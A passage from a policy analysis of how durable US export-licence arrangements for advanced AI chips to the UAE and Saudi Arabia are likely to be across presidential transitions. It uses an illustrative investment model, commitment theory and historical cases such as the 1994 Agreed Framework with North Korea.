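So far BIS has been reluctant to shut down chips already in use. In May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, but it allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator or give a timeline for that notice.

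### How long a site lasts without new chips

This invented example roughly illustrates how quickly a refusal would take effect. A site receives 100,000 chips at the start of each year for four years, then none. Each chip works for five years. The last column is based on deliveries continuing at 100,000 a year.

| Year | New chips | Chips in service | In service if deliveries had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
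| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |

Suppose year 5 starts in January 2029 and the new president refuses every licence. For the first year, the site has as many chips as it had under the old president. The stock then falls by 100,000 a year, and the site has none left in January 2033, when the next term begins. Over the four-year term, the site gets one million chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year), compared with two million if deliveries had continued.

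Counting chips understates the loss because newer chips are more powerful. If each year's chips were 40 per cent more powerful than the last, missing the year 5 delivery would leave the site with 20 per cent fewer chips but about 35 per cent less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Customers who train the largest models would probably leave well before year 9. Those with less demanding work could stay longer, and real chips do not all stop working after exactly five years.

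A buyer that expected a cut-off could order early. An extra 100,000 chips in year 4 would raise the stock in every year from 4 to 8, but the site would still be empty in year 9. Storing some of them for later would postpone that date, but expensive chips would age in a warehouse. G42 can currently import without a numerical limit, so its constraint would be how many buildings and power connections it had ready. The wartime delays in Abu Dhabi could therefore leave it with fewer chips when a cut-off came. If the site in the example had received only two deliveries before the cut-off, it would never have had more than 200,000 chips.

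### The rule that never took effect

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The 18 closest US allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries could get practically none. According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule set caps for most other countries, with a separate track for data centres that met strict security conditions.

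The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle group, where the basic cap was about 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027. A government could double that by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company that qualified for the data-centre track could buy up to about 320,000 over two years. Later reports gave a figure of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, ten times what the basic cap allowed over three years.

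The American chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), complained in April about the rule's worldwide licensing regime, with "a country-by-country quota system" that covered mainstream products as well as the most advanced ones. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most companies would have had to comply from 15 May, the day Trump appeared at the Abu Dhabi campus.

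Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed for repeal. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that the policy only stated how it meant to use its discretion. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis. BIS repealed it in the November rule, 18 months after the press release.

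In the meantime, exporters had to rely on a promise not to enforce the law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that the limitation period for export violations is five years, although companies could argue that they had relied on the announcement. In principle, a new administration could investigate a shipment from June 2025 as late as June 2030. Gulf buyers face less of this risk because the chips they received in that period generally had licences. But a deal that depended on BIS not enforcing a rule would be weaker than one written into the regulations.

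The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule shows that a new president can drop a predecessor's chip policy within four months. It is weaker evidence that a president could drop the Gulf deals as easily, because they will have been running for more than three years by January 2029. Nobody had yet built a business around the Diffusion Rule's quotas, and the companies that would have had to comply with the rule wanted it gone. Those same companies would lose sales if a president cut off chip exports to the Gulf.

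### Samsung and SK Hynix lose their standing approvals

The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix had an arrangement closer to G42's current one. Both run large factories in China that depend on American equipment. In 2023 the Biden administration gave them open-ended permission to receive it through a status called validated end user, which let suppliers ship tools to the named factories without applying for a licence each time.

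The Trump administration announced in late August 2025 that it would end this status, even though South Korea is a treaty ally and had pledged only a month earlier to invest $350 billion in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC soon received similar notice that the approval for its Nanjing factory would end on 31 December. Fortune (2025) reported that suppliers would then have to apply for individual approvals.

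The factories stayed open. As the date approached, Washington gave Samsung and SK Hynix an annual licence for 2026, according to The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025), a Reuters report. This may have been partly to reduce paperwork, since TrendForce cites an American estimate that individual licensing could require up to 1,000 approvals a year. The annual system avoids most of these applications but requires the companies to predict which tools and parts they will need. Washington also reportedly kept its ban on equipment for expanding or upgrading the factories.

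A Gulf data centre under the same terms could replace broken parts but not install the next generation of chips, so it would keep operating but slowly become uncompetitive. BIS could also bring the UAE back into the licensing system with little extra paperwork, because it estimated that the whole July 2026 rule, military goods included, would save only about 50 licence applications a year.

The comparison is imperfect because the Korean factories are in China, the main target of American controls, so officials had a security reason to limit them that does not apply to the UAE. Still, their case suggests that a named company with a standing approval is more likely to have its permission shortened and narrowed than to face a sudden ban.

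### Microsoft and G42 under two presidents

Microsoft's partnership with G42 is the best example of a Gulf chip arrangement that survived a change of president. It began in April 2024 with the Biden administration's encouragement. G42 had promised to remove Huawei equipment, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Republican committee chairmen objected that summer over the same Chinese connections that Democrats later raised against Trump's deals.

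Trump's victory did not end the arrangement. Microsoft said in November 2025 that Biden-era licences had let it build up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more that September. By July 2026, Microsoft no longer needed chip licences for the UAE.

But Microsoft is an American company, and the licences were for chips in its own data centres. American officials can question its executives and fine it at home. G42's direct purchases began only under Trump. The 2025 transition was also an easy test, because the new president wanted to export more chips than the old one. A change to a stricter president would be a much harder test, and no Gulf arrangement has been through one.

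### Reversals by the same president

The Gulf states cannot count on stable terms before January 2029 either. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China by requiring a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell there. By August the administration had agreed to let the sales resume in return for a share of the revenue, and the following January it began to consider licences for the much more powerful H200.

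The Affiliates Rule was in force for an even shorter time. BIS issued it in September 2025 to extend its restrictions on listed companies to any business at least half owned by those companies. About six weeks later, the administration suspended the rule for a year as part of a bargain in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025)). The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted with some surprise that the news came from the Treasury secretary in a television interview rather than from BIS. When the year ran out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

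These changes went in both directions, and some had little to do with chips. The UAE, for example, got easier access in July 2026, partly as a reward for its help against Iran. It could lose that access in a quarrel over oil, Sudan or trade with China, even if G42 had followed every rule. The November 2026 rule already includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export system.

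G42's deadline of 6 April 2027 is the most obvious opportunity for a change, since BIS would not have to revoke anything. The administration could extend the approvals of G42 and Core42, replace them with a capped licence, or use the deadline to ask for more investment. Given its record with other buyers, it is quite likely to make some new demand.

### What the parties might do after the 2028 election

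Neither party has chosen its 2028 candidate, and politicians have said far more about chips for China than about chips for the Gulf. Any forecast of either party's policies therefore has to rely on what its leading members have supported or opposed so far.

Democratic leaders have criticised the Gulf deals most strongly. But in 2025, when Schumer, Warren and their colleagues asked for the deals to be reconsidered, they also called for safeguards, which implies that they could accept exports on stricter terms. In March 2026 Warren and six other Democrats tried to restore tougher controls elsewhere by introducing *S. J. RES. 112* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would overturn the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The last Democratic administration capped chip exports to the Gulf while granting licences to Microsoft. A Democratic president who returned to that approach would probably limit quantities,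 check customers more closely and favour American operators over Emirati ones.

G42 would be the most exposed. Its executives sat on the board of the Trump family's World Liberty Financial, and the Democratic House will have had two years to investigate before the next president takes office. The July 2026 rule would also be easy to attack. Its Federal Register notice justifies better treatment for the UAE by putting Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, over 25 times the Commerce Department's own figure for the entire Middle East.

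A Republican successor would have more reason to keep the deals, particularly one who had served in the administration that made them. JD Vance, the vice president and an obvious possible candidate, has been less clear about the Gulf than David Sacks, who wanted the world to run on American chips. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States. That is compatible with some exports to Abu Dhabi, but it would also support giving American sites priority if chips were scarce. Other Republicans, such as Tom Cotton and Jim Banks, have focused more on smuggling and on supply for American buyers. Their bills mostly target China, so a Republican president could satisfy much of the party by adding location checks to Gulf exports.

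Tighter terms seem likely under a Democratic president and possible under a Republican, but a complete cut-off seems unlikely under either. Nvidia and the American cloud companies would fight a cut-off, and a president could get most of what critics want by limiting new shipments. American-run data centres look safest, because Microsoft's licences survived one change of administration and BIS exempted American companies when it tightened the rules for five other countries in November. Humain is easier to put pressure on than G42 as long as Humain needs a licence for every new batch of chips, though G42 has more political enemies.

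Clear evidence that the Chinese military had benefited from chips in the Gulf would change these odds. Members of both parties have made that risk their main objection to the deals, and even Trump would find it hard to defend the buyer responsible.

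## When a partner can rely on a revocable promise

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be damaging or difficult for its maker. The American promises in the chip deals fit this definition poorly, since BIS can revoke a licence without notice and change a rule overnight. G42 and Humain are building anyway, and they may be right to, because they only need the risk of reversal to be low enough that the expected gains cover their upfront spending.

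### Why a government breaks promises it meant to keep

A new president with different views could break a chip deal, but the president who made it could also have reason to. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using patents as an example. A government that wants inventions should promise inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to break its promise. This is the time-inconsistency problem, in which a promise worth making today is no longer worth keeping later. Inventors expect this, so they invent less.

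In a two-period version of the problem, investors make a decision x₁ in the first period and the government sets a policy π₂ in the second. If the government waits until the second period to choose π₂, it treats x₁ as fixed. The best plan would also account for the effect of π₂ on x₁, because investors base x₁ on the policy they expect. Waiting does no harm only if π₂ has no effect on x₁, or if a change in x₁ would neither help nor hurt the government's goals.

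In a chip deal, x₁ is the data centre and π₂ is the later supply of chips. Washington has reason to promise a steady supply while it wants Gulf money and wants G42 to give up its Huawei equipment. Once it gets both, it can ask for more before allowing the next shipment. The July 2026 rule is especially vulnerable to this problem because it partly rewards help the UAE has already given, in this year's war and, as Freifeld reported, in decades of cooperation against Iran's proxies. A president who withdrew the reward would mainly risk getting less help next time.

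Kydland and Prescott's other well-known example works in the partner's favour. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but if people do build there, it will pay for dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build. In the same way, a president who would never have approved a huge campus in Abu Dhabi might keep supplying one that already serves American customers. This gives the Gulf firms a reason to build as much as they can before January 2029.

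Kydland and Prescott proposed that governments follow simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and that the rules be slow to change. They suggested that Congress could write rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. With the same delay, a chip restriction ordered in January 2029 would start in January 2031, after about two new generations of Nvidia chips. Congress seems very unlikely to accept such a delay for a security control. Kydland and Prescott also allowed an exception for emergencies, and a president could call almost any case of smuggling an emergency.

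### Tying hands and sinking costs

Another solution is to give the other side a way to punish a broken promise. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that the law gives companies a "right" to be sued. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money. BIS can offer its partners very little legal recourse, because Congress has exempted export controls from most court review.

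Schelling also suggested dividing a bargain into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then not pay. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks much at a time. The small first licences of November 2025 protected Washington in this way, but they did not protect the Gulf firms, which have to build before most of the chips arrive.

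A government can also stake its reputation on a promise, but Schelling noted that this requires publicity, because others have to know both what it promised and what it did. If the US promises the UAE a yearly quota in an unpublished text, a later president could ignore the quota with little damage to the country's reputation, because other governments would not know it had existed.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, which means arranging to face a penalty later if they do not follow through, such as anger from voters. Or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops. The Gulf partners have sunk far more money into building data centres than Washington has into issuing licences, which cost it almost nothing. The construction is good evidence that the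 UAE wants the deal to last, but it is no evidence of whether the next US president will keep it.

Washington is not tightly bound to its promises either. Few American voters would notice if BIS refused Humain's next licence. Any embarrassment would fall mainly on the president who made the promise, and a successor who had campaigned against the Gulf deals might gain votes by ending them. Moon and Souva (2016) argue in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* that research on these "audience costs" often overlooks the theoretical context in which they matter. Audience costs may help a leader in a crisis convince a rival that he is serious. But the Gulf states' main problem is that even if they are quite sure Trump wants to sell them chips, they don't know whether his successor will.

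Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war, which makes it easier to carry out a threat. An American-owned data centre in the Gulf has a similar double effect, because the company pays for it in advance and a later president who cut off its chips would harm an American business.

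### A model of the partner's decision

A simple model shows how much risk a partner can accept. The partner gains b a year from the deal, pays c a year for security compliance and spends K at the start. It values money a year from now at δ times money today. The deal is certain to last the first year. After that, Washington may cancel it for good, with probability h each year.

In the first year the partner earns b − c. It earns the same in the second year only if the deal survives, which happens with probability 1 − h, so the second year is worth δ(1 − h)(b − c) at the start. Each later year is worth δ(1 − h) times the year before. If the deal has no end date, the total is (b − c) / (1 − δ(1 − h)), and the deal is worthwhile for the partner if this is at least K.

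Suppose b = 10, c = 4, δ = 0.95 and K = 30. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. With no risk of cancellation, the deal is worth 120, four times what the partner spends to enter it. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent it is worth about 41, and at 25 per cent about 21. Above a yearly risk of about 16 per cent, the deal is worth less than the partner spends to enter it.

The table adds two variations. In one, Washington cancels without warning no more often than before, but it raises the partner's compliance costs from 4 to 6 after the first year. In the other, costs stay at 4 and the partner has a fallback worth 12 if the deal ends, such as other customers for the site or another supplier.

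| Yearly risk of cancellation | Value with costs of 4 | Value if costs rise to 6 after year 1 | Value with costs of 4 and a fallback worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 82 | 120 |
| 10% | 41.4 | 29.6 | 49.2 |
| 16% | 29.7 | 21.8 | 38.7 |
| 25% | 20.9 | 15.9 | 30.8 |

The rise in costs matters because new terms are more likely than outright cancellation. At a 10 per cent risk, a partner that would have signed on the original terms would not sign if it expected the increase. It should therefore weigh what Washington may ask for later as carefully as the chance of a cut-off.

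The fallback column adds the option of Chinese supply, which the basic model leaves out. If Huawei could supply enough chips, a Gulf firm that stayed on good terms with it would lose less when an American deal ended. But Washington might cancel the deal if it caught G42 hedging in this way. Eden and Molot's *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* describes a similar situation in foreign investment, where a bargain between two sides becomes a bargain among three when a second group of companies enters a country. At a 25 per cent risk, the partner in the model signs if it has the fallback and refuses if it does not. Washington's reliability therefore matters more to its partners when it asks them to give up Chinese suppliers.

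The constant yearly risk is also unrealistic, because much of the danger comes with a new president. A risk of 16 per cent a year adds up to about an even chance of cancellation over four years. Suppose instead that the deal faces an even chance of cancellation on each inauguration day and is safe in between. A partner that starts at the beginning of a term values the deal at about 38. One that starts with two years left values it at about 29, which is less than it has to spend. Humain's large-scale deployment with Nvidia would begin with about a year and a half of Trump's term left.

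The model omits other factors that could change the answer in either direction. The UAE may value an AI industry for its prestige, or because it gives the United States a reason to defend the country. Chips already delivered keep earning money after a cut-off, which works like a fallback. The partner buys chips every year, so much of its spending would stop if the shipments did.

### Revocation for breach and for political reasons

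The model treats every cancellation alike, but a cancellation's effect depends on the reason for it. BIS enforces the buyer's promise when it revokes a licence because the buyer let chips go to China, but a new president who revokes one because he dislikes the deal weakens the American promise. A partner that expects to lose its chips anyway also has less reason to follow the rules.

For example, a partner that has already built its site can skip the security measures and save the 4 a year, but then there is a 20 per cent chance each year that Washington finds out and cancels. With no political risk, honesty is worth 120 to the partner and cheating about 42. At a political risk of 10 per cent a year, honesty is worth about 41 and cheating 32. At 25 per cent, honesty is worth about 21 and cheating 23. Cheating becomes the better choice when the risk rises above about 19 per cent. A president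 who threatens the Gulf deals to look tough on China could therefore make diversion to China more likely.

Under a good deal, the US would almost certainly revoke its promise soon after a breach, but would find it slow or expensive to revoke for political reasons. Schelling's advice on threats and promises helps with the first part. He argued that a bargain may have to depend on something both sides can observe, even if that is not what they really care about. BIS cares about whether the Chinese military benefits, but that is hard to prove, so it could instead penalise missing racks, refused inspections or failure to report the names of large customers.

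The penalties should also vary with the size of the violation. Schelling noted that a threat to end all foreign aid may not be believable, because it would hurt the donor too, but a threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe. BIS could respond to a late customer report by holding back a tenth of the next shipment. If its only penalty is to shut G42 out completely, officials who want to keep good relations with Abu Dhabi may overlook minor violations until there is a major one.

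The two governments could limit political revocation by agreeing on a notice period, a right to receive chips already on order, or compensation. These protections would not apply after a proven breach, since a warning would give a smuggler time to move the chips. Like the right to be sued, compensation puts a price on breaking the promise without making it impossible. Congress would probably have to fund it.

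The government that wants to leave the deal also decides whether the partner has broken it. A president who wanted to avoid paying compensation could claim a breach and say the evidence was classified. Joint inspectors or an outside panel would make this harder, but no president is likely to let outsiders decide whether China has obtained American chips. A more modest arrangement might require BIS to give its evidence to the partner and to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. Clear breaches would then be easy to punish, and a weak accusation would at least embarrass the administration that made it.

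Some grounds for revocation fit neither category. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the new rule and its security risks. A later president could withdraw the rule's favourable treatment of MGX because of the company's dealings with World Liberty, even if every chip were where it should be. MGX would see that decision as political, but protecting companies against such decisions would also protect any favours they had obtained improperly.

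The July rule does little to distinguish these cases. It sets no detailed security conditions for G42 to break, and the administration could let the company's approval lapse without accusing it of wrongdoing.

### The obsolescing bargain on both sides

Once the partner in the model has spent K, it will stay in the deal at any yearly cost below 10. Washington could raise the cost of compliance from 4 to 9 and the partner would still be better off staying, though it would not have signed on those terms. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the obsolescing bargain. A foreign mining company gets good terms before it invests because it can invest elsewhere. After it has dug the mine, the host government can raise taxes or take the mine over.

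According to Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004), the idea fits the nationalisations of mines and oil fields in the 1970s but fits manufacturing much less well. A company with advanced technology can keep its bargaining power by continually supplying new products that the host country cannot make itself. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained power after they arrived, as they built ties with local firms.

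In the chip deals, the roles are partly reversed. The Gulf company has the fixed investment, on its own soil, and Washington can change the terms because it controls the supply. Washington's power does not fade as a mining company's did, because the UAE cannot learn to make GB300s and will want whatever replaces them. But it does vary. Just after a big delivery, a Gulf firm could refuse new demands for a year or two because its chips would keep running. It would be weaker when those chips aged or its customers wanted the next generation.

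Vernon's original version applies to the American companies in the Gulf. Once Microsoft or Oracle has equipment in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could raise the price of electricity or demand access to data, though it has reason not to, because these companies bring customers and new chips. Emirati investors in the United States face the same kind of risk, since the US government could change its rules on foreign owners after they have put money into a data centre in Texas.

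These exposed assets could make both sides' promises more believable. Schelling noted that countries once exchanged hostages for this purpose. If either side breaks its word, the other can respond by targeting its property, whether American property in Abu Dhabi or Emirati property in Texas. The UAE may therefore get a more reliable supply of chips by attracting American data centres than by keeping its own investment pledge.

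Political allies can protect a fixed investment too. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation, while its rival Anaconda got none. Eden and colleagues cite research attributing this difference to the alliances Kennecott had built in Chile and abroad. If G42 had American shareholders, people in the United States would have their own money at risk, which may be one of the better arguments for the sale that BIS has pushed G42 towards.

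### Whether Congress would make the promise stronger

The political scientist Lisa Martin argues that legislatures make a democracy's promises more credible. A president can sign an agreement alone but often needs laws or money to carry it out. If Congress takes part in a deal, foreign governments learn in advance what Congress will accept, and Congress has less reason to obstruct the deal later. In a review of Martin's book *Democratic Commitments*, Alm and Burkhart describe her evidence from American food aid to countries including Egypt and India. Attempts to use the aid in ways that required long-term commitments failed without Congress's support. Denmark's parliament gets involved early in European negotiations, and the country has a good record of carrying out what it agrees to. Alm and Burkhart find the historical cases stronger than the statistics, which rely largely on other researchers'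 data.

This argument is harder to apply to the chip deals, because BIS can license chips on its own, whereas food aid needs money that Congress votes on. Congressional support would make a hostile chip law or spending condition less likely. It would do less to stop a president from ending licence approvals, unless Congress also limited that power by law.

Martin also argues that going to Congress signals that a president intends to comply, because a treaty takes more time and effort than an executive agreement (Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*). In a later draft, *International Institutions* (Martin (2010)), she works out how much time and effort joining should take. Suppose a reliable government gains 8 from keeping a deal and an unreliable one gains 2, while either would get 5 by breaking it, after any penalty. If joining takes time and effort worth 4, both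 types join, and the partner cannot tell them apart. If it takes 6, only the reliable government joins, because the other would end up with a loss even if it cheated. If it takes 9, neither joins.

This may help a partner judge the president who makes the deal, but it is weaker evidence about the next one. Trump could spend months winning votes for a Saudi chip agreement and prove that he meant it. His successor would not have made that effort and might want something different. Martin herself calls international institutions "weak commitment" devices, which make some governments, but not all, keep promises they would otherwise break.

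Approval itself may do little to make a deal last, because presidents may seek it mainly for deals that already have broad support and would probably have lasted anyway. Martin's draft cites a study that found this pattern in an IMF commitment on currency practices. The states that signed were the ones that would have found it easy to comply, and the legal commitment added little.

Legal scholars disagree about which form of approval would make a promise more reliable. *Samsons or Methuselahs*, an essay on the durability of treaties, contrasts Martin's view with Oona Hathaway's. Hathaway argues that a president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty more easily than from other agreements. She also notes that the Senate's consent does not guarantee that Congress will pass the laws a treaty needs. Her objection is specific to treaties, so Martin's broader claim about legislatures could still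 hold. An agreement that both chambers put into a statute would be harder for one president to undo.

This would require the president to give up some control. Posner and Vermeule observe that the ways for an executive to gain credibility tend to have that effect, and Trump has valued the freedom to change chip policy in the middle of a negotiation. He could also ask Congress and lose, and the Gulf states would then learn that the deal had less support than they had hoped.

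A stricter deal could still be worth signing for the Gulf states if Congress supported it. In the model, a deal with a 16 per cent yearly risk of cancellation is worth just under 30, which is too little for the partner to sign. Suppose Democrats in Congress agreed to support the deal in return for tighter inspections, which raised the yearly cost of compliance from 4 to 5. If their support halved the risk to 8 per cent, the deal would be worth about 40.

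## How earlier executive agreements fared under new presidents

Nobody has measured how much congressional support would lower the risk that a president cancels a chip deal. The closest evidence comes from studies of how long American agreements stay in force and how often countries abandon alliances after a change of leader. Some individual deals are also useful comparisons, including two with the UAE.

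### Treaties stay in force longer

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared the 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that appeared between 1982 and 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of binding American agreements. He used survival analysis to study how long they lasted, treating an agreement as ended once it dropped off the list. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he accounted for the president, the partner country, the subject and whether the president's opponents held power in Congress.

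Nyarko attributes the difference to the political effort needed to win over two-thirds of the Senate. Like Martin, he treats that effort as a sign of commitment, so partners should trust treaties more. Other legal scholars had argued that the United States could give up treaties, since executive agreements are easier to make and equally binding under international law. The Senate approved only 19 treaties during the Obama administration. If Nyarko is right, giving up treaties would deprive presidents of one of the few ways they can show unusual commitment.

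Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. His method therefore does not distinguish an agreement that expires on schedule from one that a president cancels. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four agreements to sell surplus farm goods to Taiwan, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count the end of each as a failure, although the two governments cooperated throughout.

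A fixed term can make cooperation possible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. They could all accept the quotas because they would soon renegotiate them. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

Koremenos checked how common such terms are in a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have an end date. This could explain much of Nyarko's result, but perhaps not all of it, because she did not repeat his analysis accounting for how long each agreement was meant to last, and 76 agreements is a small sample compared with his thousands.

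The AI chip market is a good example of the unpredictable conditions she has in mind, since nobody knows which chips will matter in five years. If BIS kept replacing Humain's licences with new ones, the deal would last even though each licence was short-lived.

Nyarko's result also applies only loosely to the chip deals because his list contains binding agreements, and the Gulf frameworks are probably nonbinding. Many of the executive agreements on his list were authorized by statute, as the food sales were. A deal that depends on one president's discretion might well fare worse than the average executive agreement on that list.

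### Why presidents' choices complicate the comparison

If presidents seek approval mainly for deals that would have lasted anyway, that alone could produce a result like Nyarko's. Suppose a country makes 200 agreements. Half have broad support, and 90 per cent of those survive for twenty years. The other half have narrow support, and only 40 per cent survive that long. Legal form has no effect on survival, but presidents prefer to make the popular agreements as treaties.

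| | Made as treaties | Made as executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Broad support | 80, of which 72 last | 20, of which 18 last |
| Narrow support | 10, of which 4 last | 90, of which 36 last |
| Total | 76 of 90 last (84%) | 54 of 110 last (49%) |

In this invented example, treaties look far more durable, but turning an unpopular executive agreement into a treaty would not make it last longer. Nyarko's controls solve part of this problem. They can account for a difference between subjects, for instance if tax agreements last longer than fishing agreements and are more often treaties. But two agreements with the same country, on the same subject and under the same president can still differ in how many senators support them.

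A foreign government that only wants to predict how long a deal will last may not need to know why treaties last longer, since it can treat a treaty as a good sign either way. The reason is much more important to a government deciding whether to ask for a treaty, because choosing that form may not itself make the deal last longer. The UAE would need to know whether a Senate vote would change the behaviour of a president who dislikes the chip deal, and Nyarko's data can't show that.

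### Democracies rarely drop allies after an election

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They checked whether countries ended alliances before the scheduled date after a new leader took office with support from different domestic groups than the previous leader. Their method avoids Koremenos's objection, because it does not count an alliance that expires on time as a broken promise.

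In non-democracies, such changes of leader were associated with ending alliances early, but in democracies they had no effect on the probability of an early end. This suggests that an election that brings a different party to power is less dangerous to an ally than it seems.

In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) gives two reasons for that consistency. Leaders of democracies need broad support, so successive leaders often share some voters. Legislatures, courts and officials can also obstruct a leader who wants a sharp change. Trump criticised NATO throughout his first term but stayed in it, which Mattes attributes partly to Congress's overwhelming votes for the alliance.

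Both explanations apply less well to the Gulf chip deals. Voters in the two parties may share some views on China, but few in either party have a stake in Humain. Congress and the courts have little power to stop BIS from tightening a licence. Alliances also often rest on treaties that a legislature has approved, whereas the chip deals are closer to trade policy, where companies and workers can easily see who gains and who loses.

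*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the research to votes at the United Nations, economic sanctions and trade. Trade was the exception, because new leaders with different supporters were more likely to change trade policy in democracies as well as in non-democracies. But much depends on who the supporters are. Mattes points out that Joe Biden kept much of Trump's trade policy, including the trade war with China, and that both men were competing for blue-collar votes.

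Her data end in 2018, and she worries that the pattern may not hold in a more polarised country, where a president might undo a policy simply because the other party made it. The chip deals face this risk because the dispute over the Emirati stake in World Liberty has made them a partisan issue, unlike chip exports to Norway.

An older study of alliances supports a more hopeful view of the UAE's position. *Terminating Alliances* (Leeds and Savun, 2007) found that countries were more likely to end an alliance early when its value to them had changed, and less likely when it was tied to cooperation on other subjects. The July 2026 rule links chips to military goods and satellites, and all three to help against Iran. A president could remove only the chips, but would have to consider the rest of the relationship.

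### North Korea and the reactors that nobody finished

The Agreed Framework of October 1994, like the chip deals, exchanged technology for security promises. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle the reactors involved. The United States would organise a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build two reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would get heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was working.

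GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) judged the Framework to be a nonbinding political agreement. The Framework had no procedure for disputes or amendments, and its preamble used "decided" where a binding text would normally use "agreed". State Department officials told GAO they had wanted flexibility to respond to North Korea's behaviour. The label was not obvious even to Congress's own staff, since the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* (1997) called the same text an executive agreement.

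Two binding agreements then filled in the details. The United States, Japan and South Korea founded KEDO in March 1995, and that December KEDO signed a supply agreement with North Korea for reactors that it expected to cost more than $4 billion. Congress did not formally approve either agreement, but it had to fund the oil every year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the annual cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million. GAO had warned that nonbinding deals can pressure Congress to pay for promises it had little part in making.

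Construction fell years behind. When George W. Bush took office in 2001, work on the reactors themselves had not begun. Republican leaders in Congress were by then pressing for new terms, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. KEDO did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, and by then it could not have operated before 2008.

In October 2002 Washington announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who opposed the Framework, later called the intelligence about it "the hammer I had been looking for", according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. At the Bush administration's urging, KEDO stopped the oil shipments. North Korea restarted its plutonium facilities, expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear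 Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited the oil cut-off and what it said were American plans for a pre-emptive attack (Congressional Research Service, 2003). KEDO formally ended the reactor project in May 2006.

The change of president was not solely to blame, because North Korea had cheated. But a president who valued the deal might have kept the plutonium freeze while demanding that North Korea stop enriching uranium. Even with a binding supply agreement, Bush's officials had little to lose on the American side by letting the deal collapse, because South Korea and Japan were paying for most of the reactors and after eight years there was no working plant to protect.

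### Iran and the limits of a review law

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went through a more elaborate process in Congress. Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Neither side signed the deal, and the Obama administration considered it a set of political commitments.

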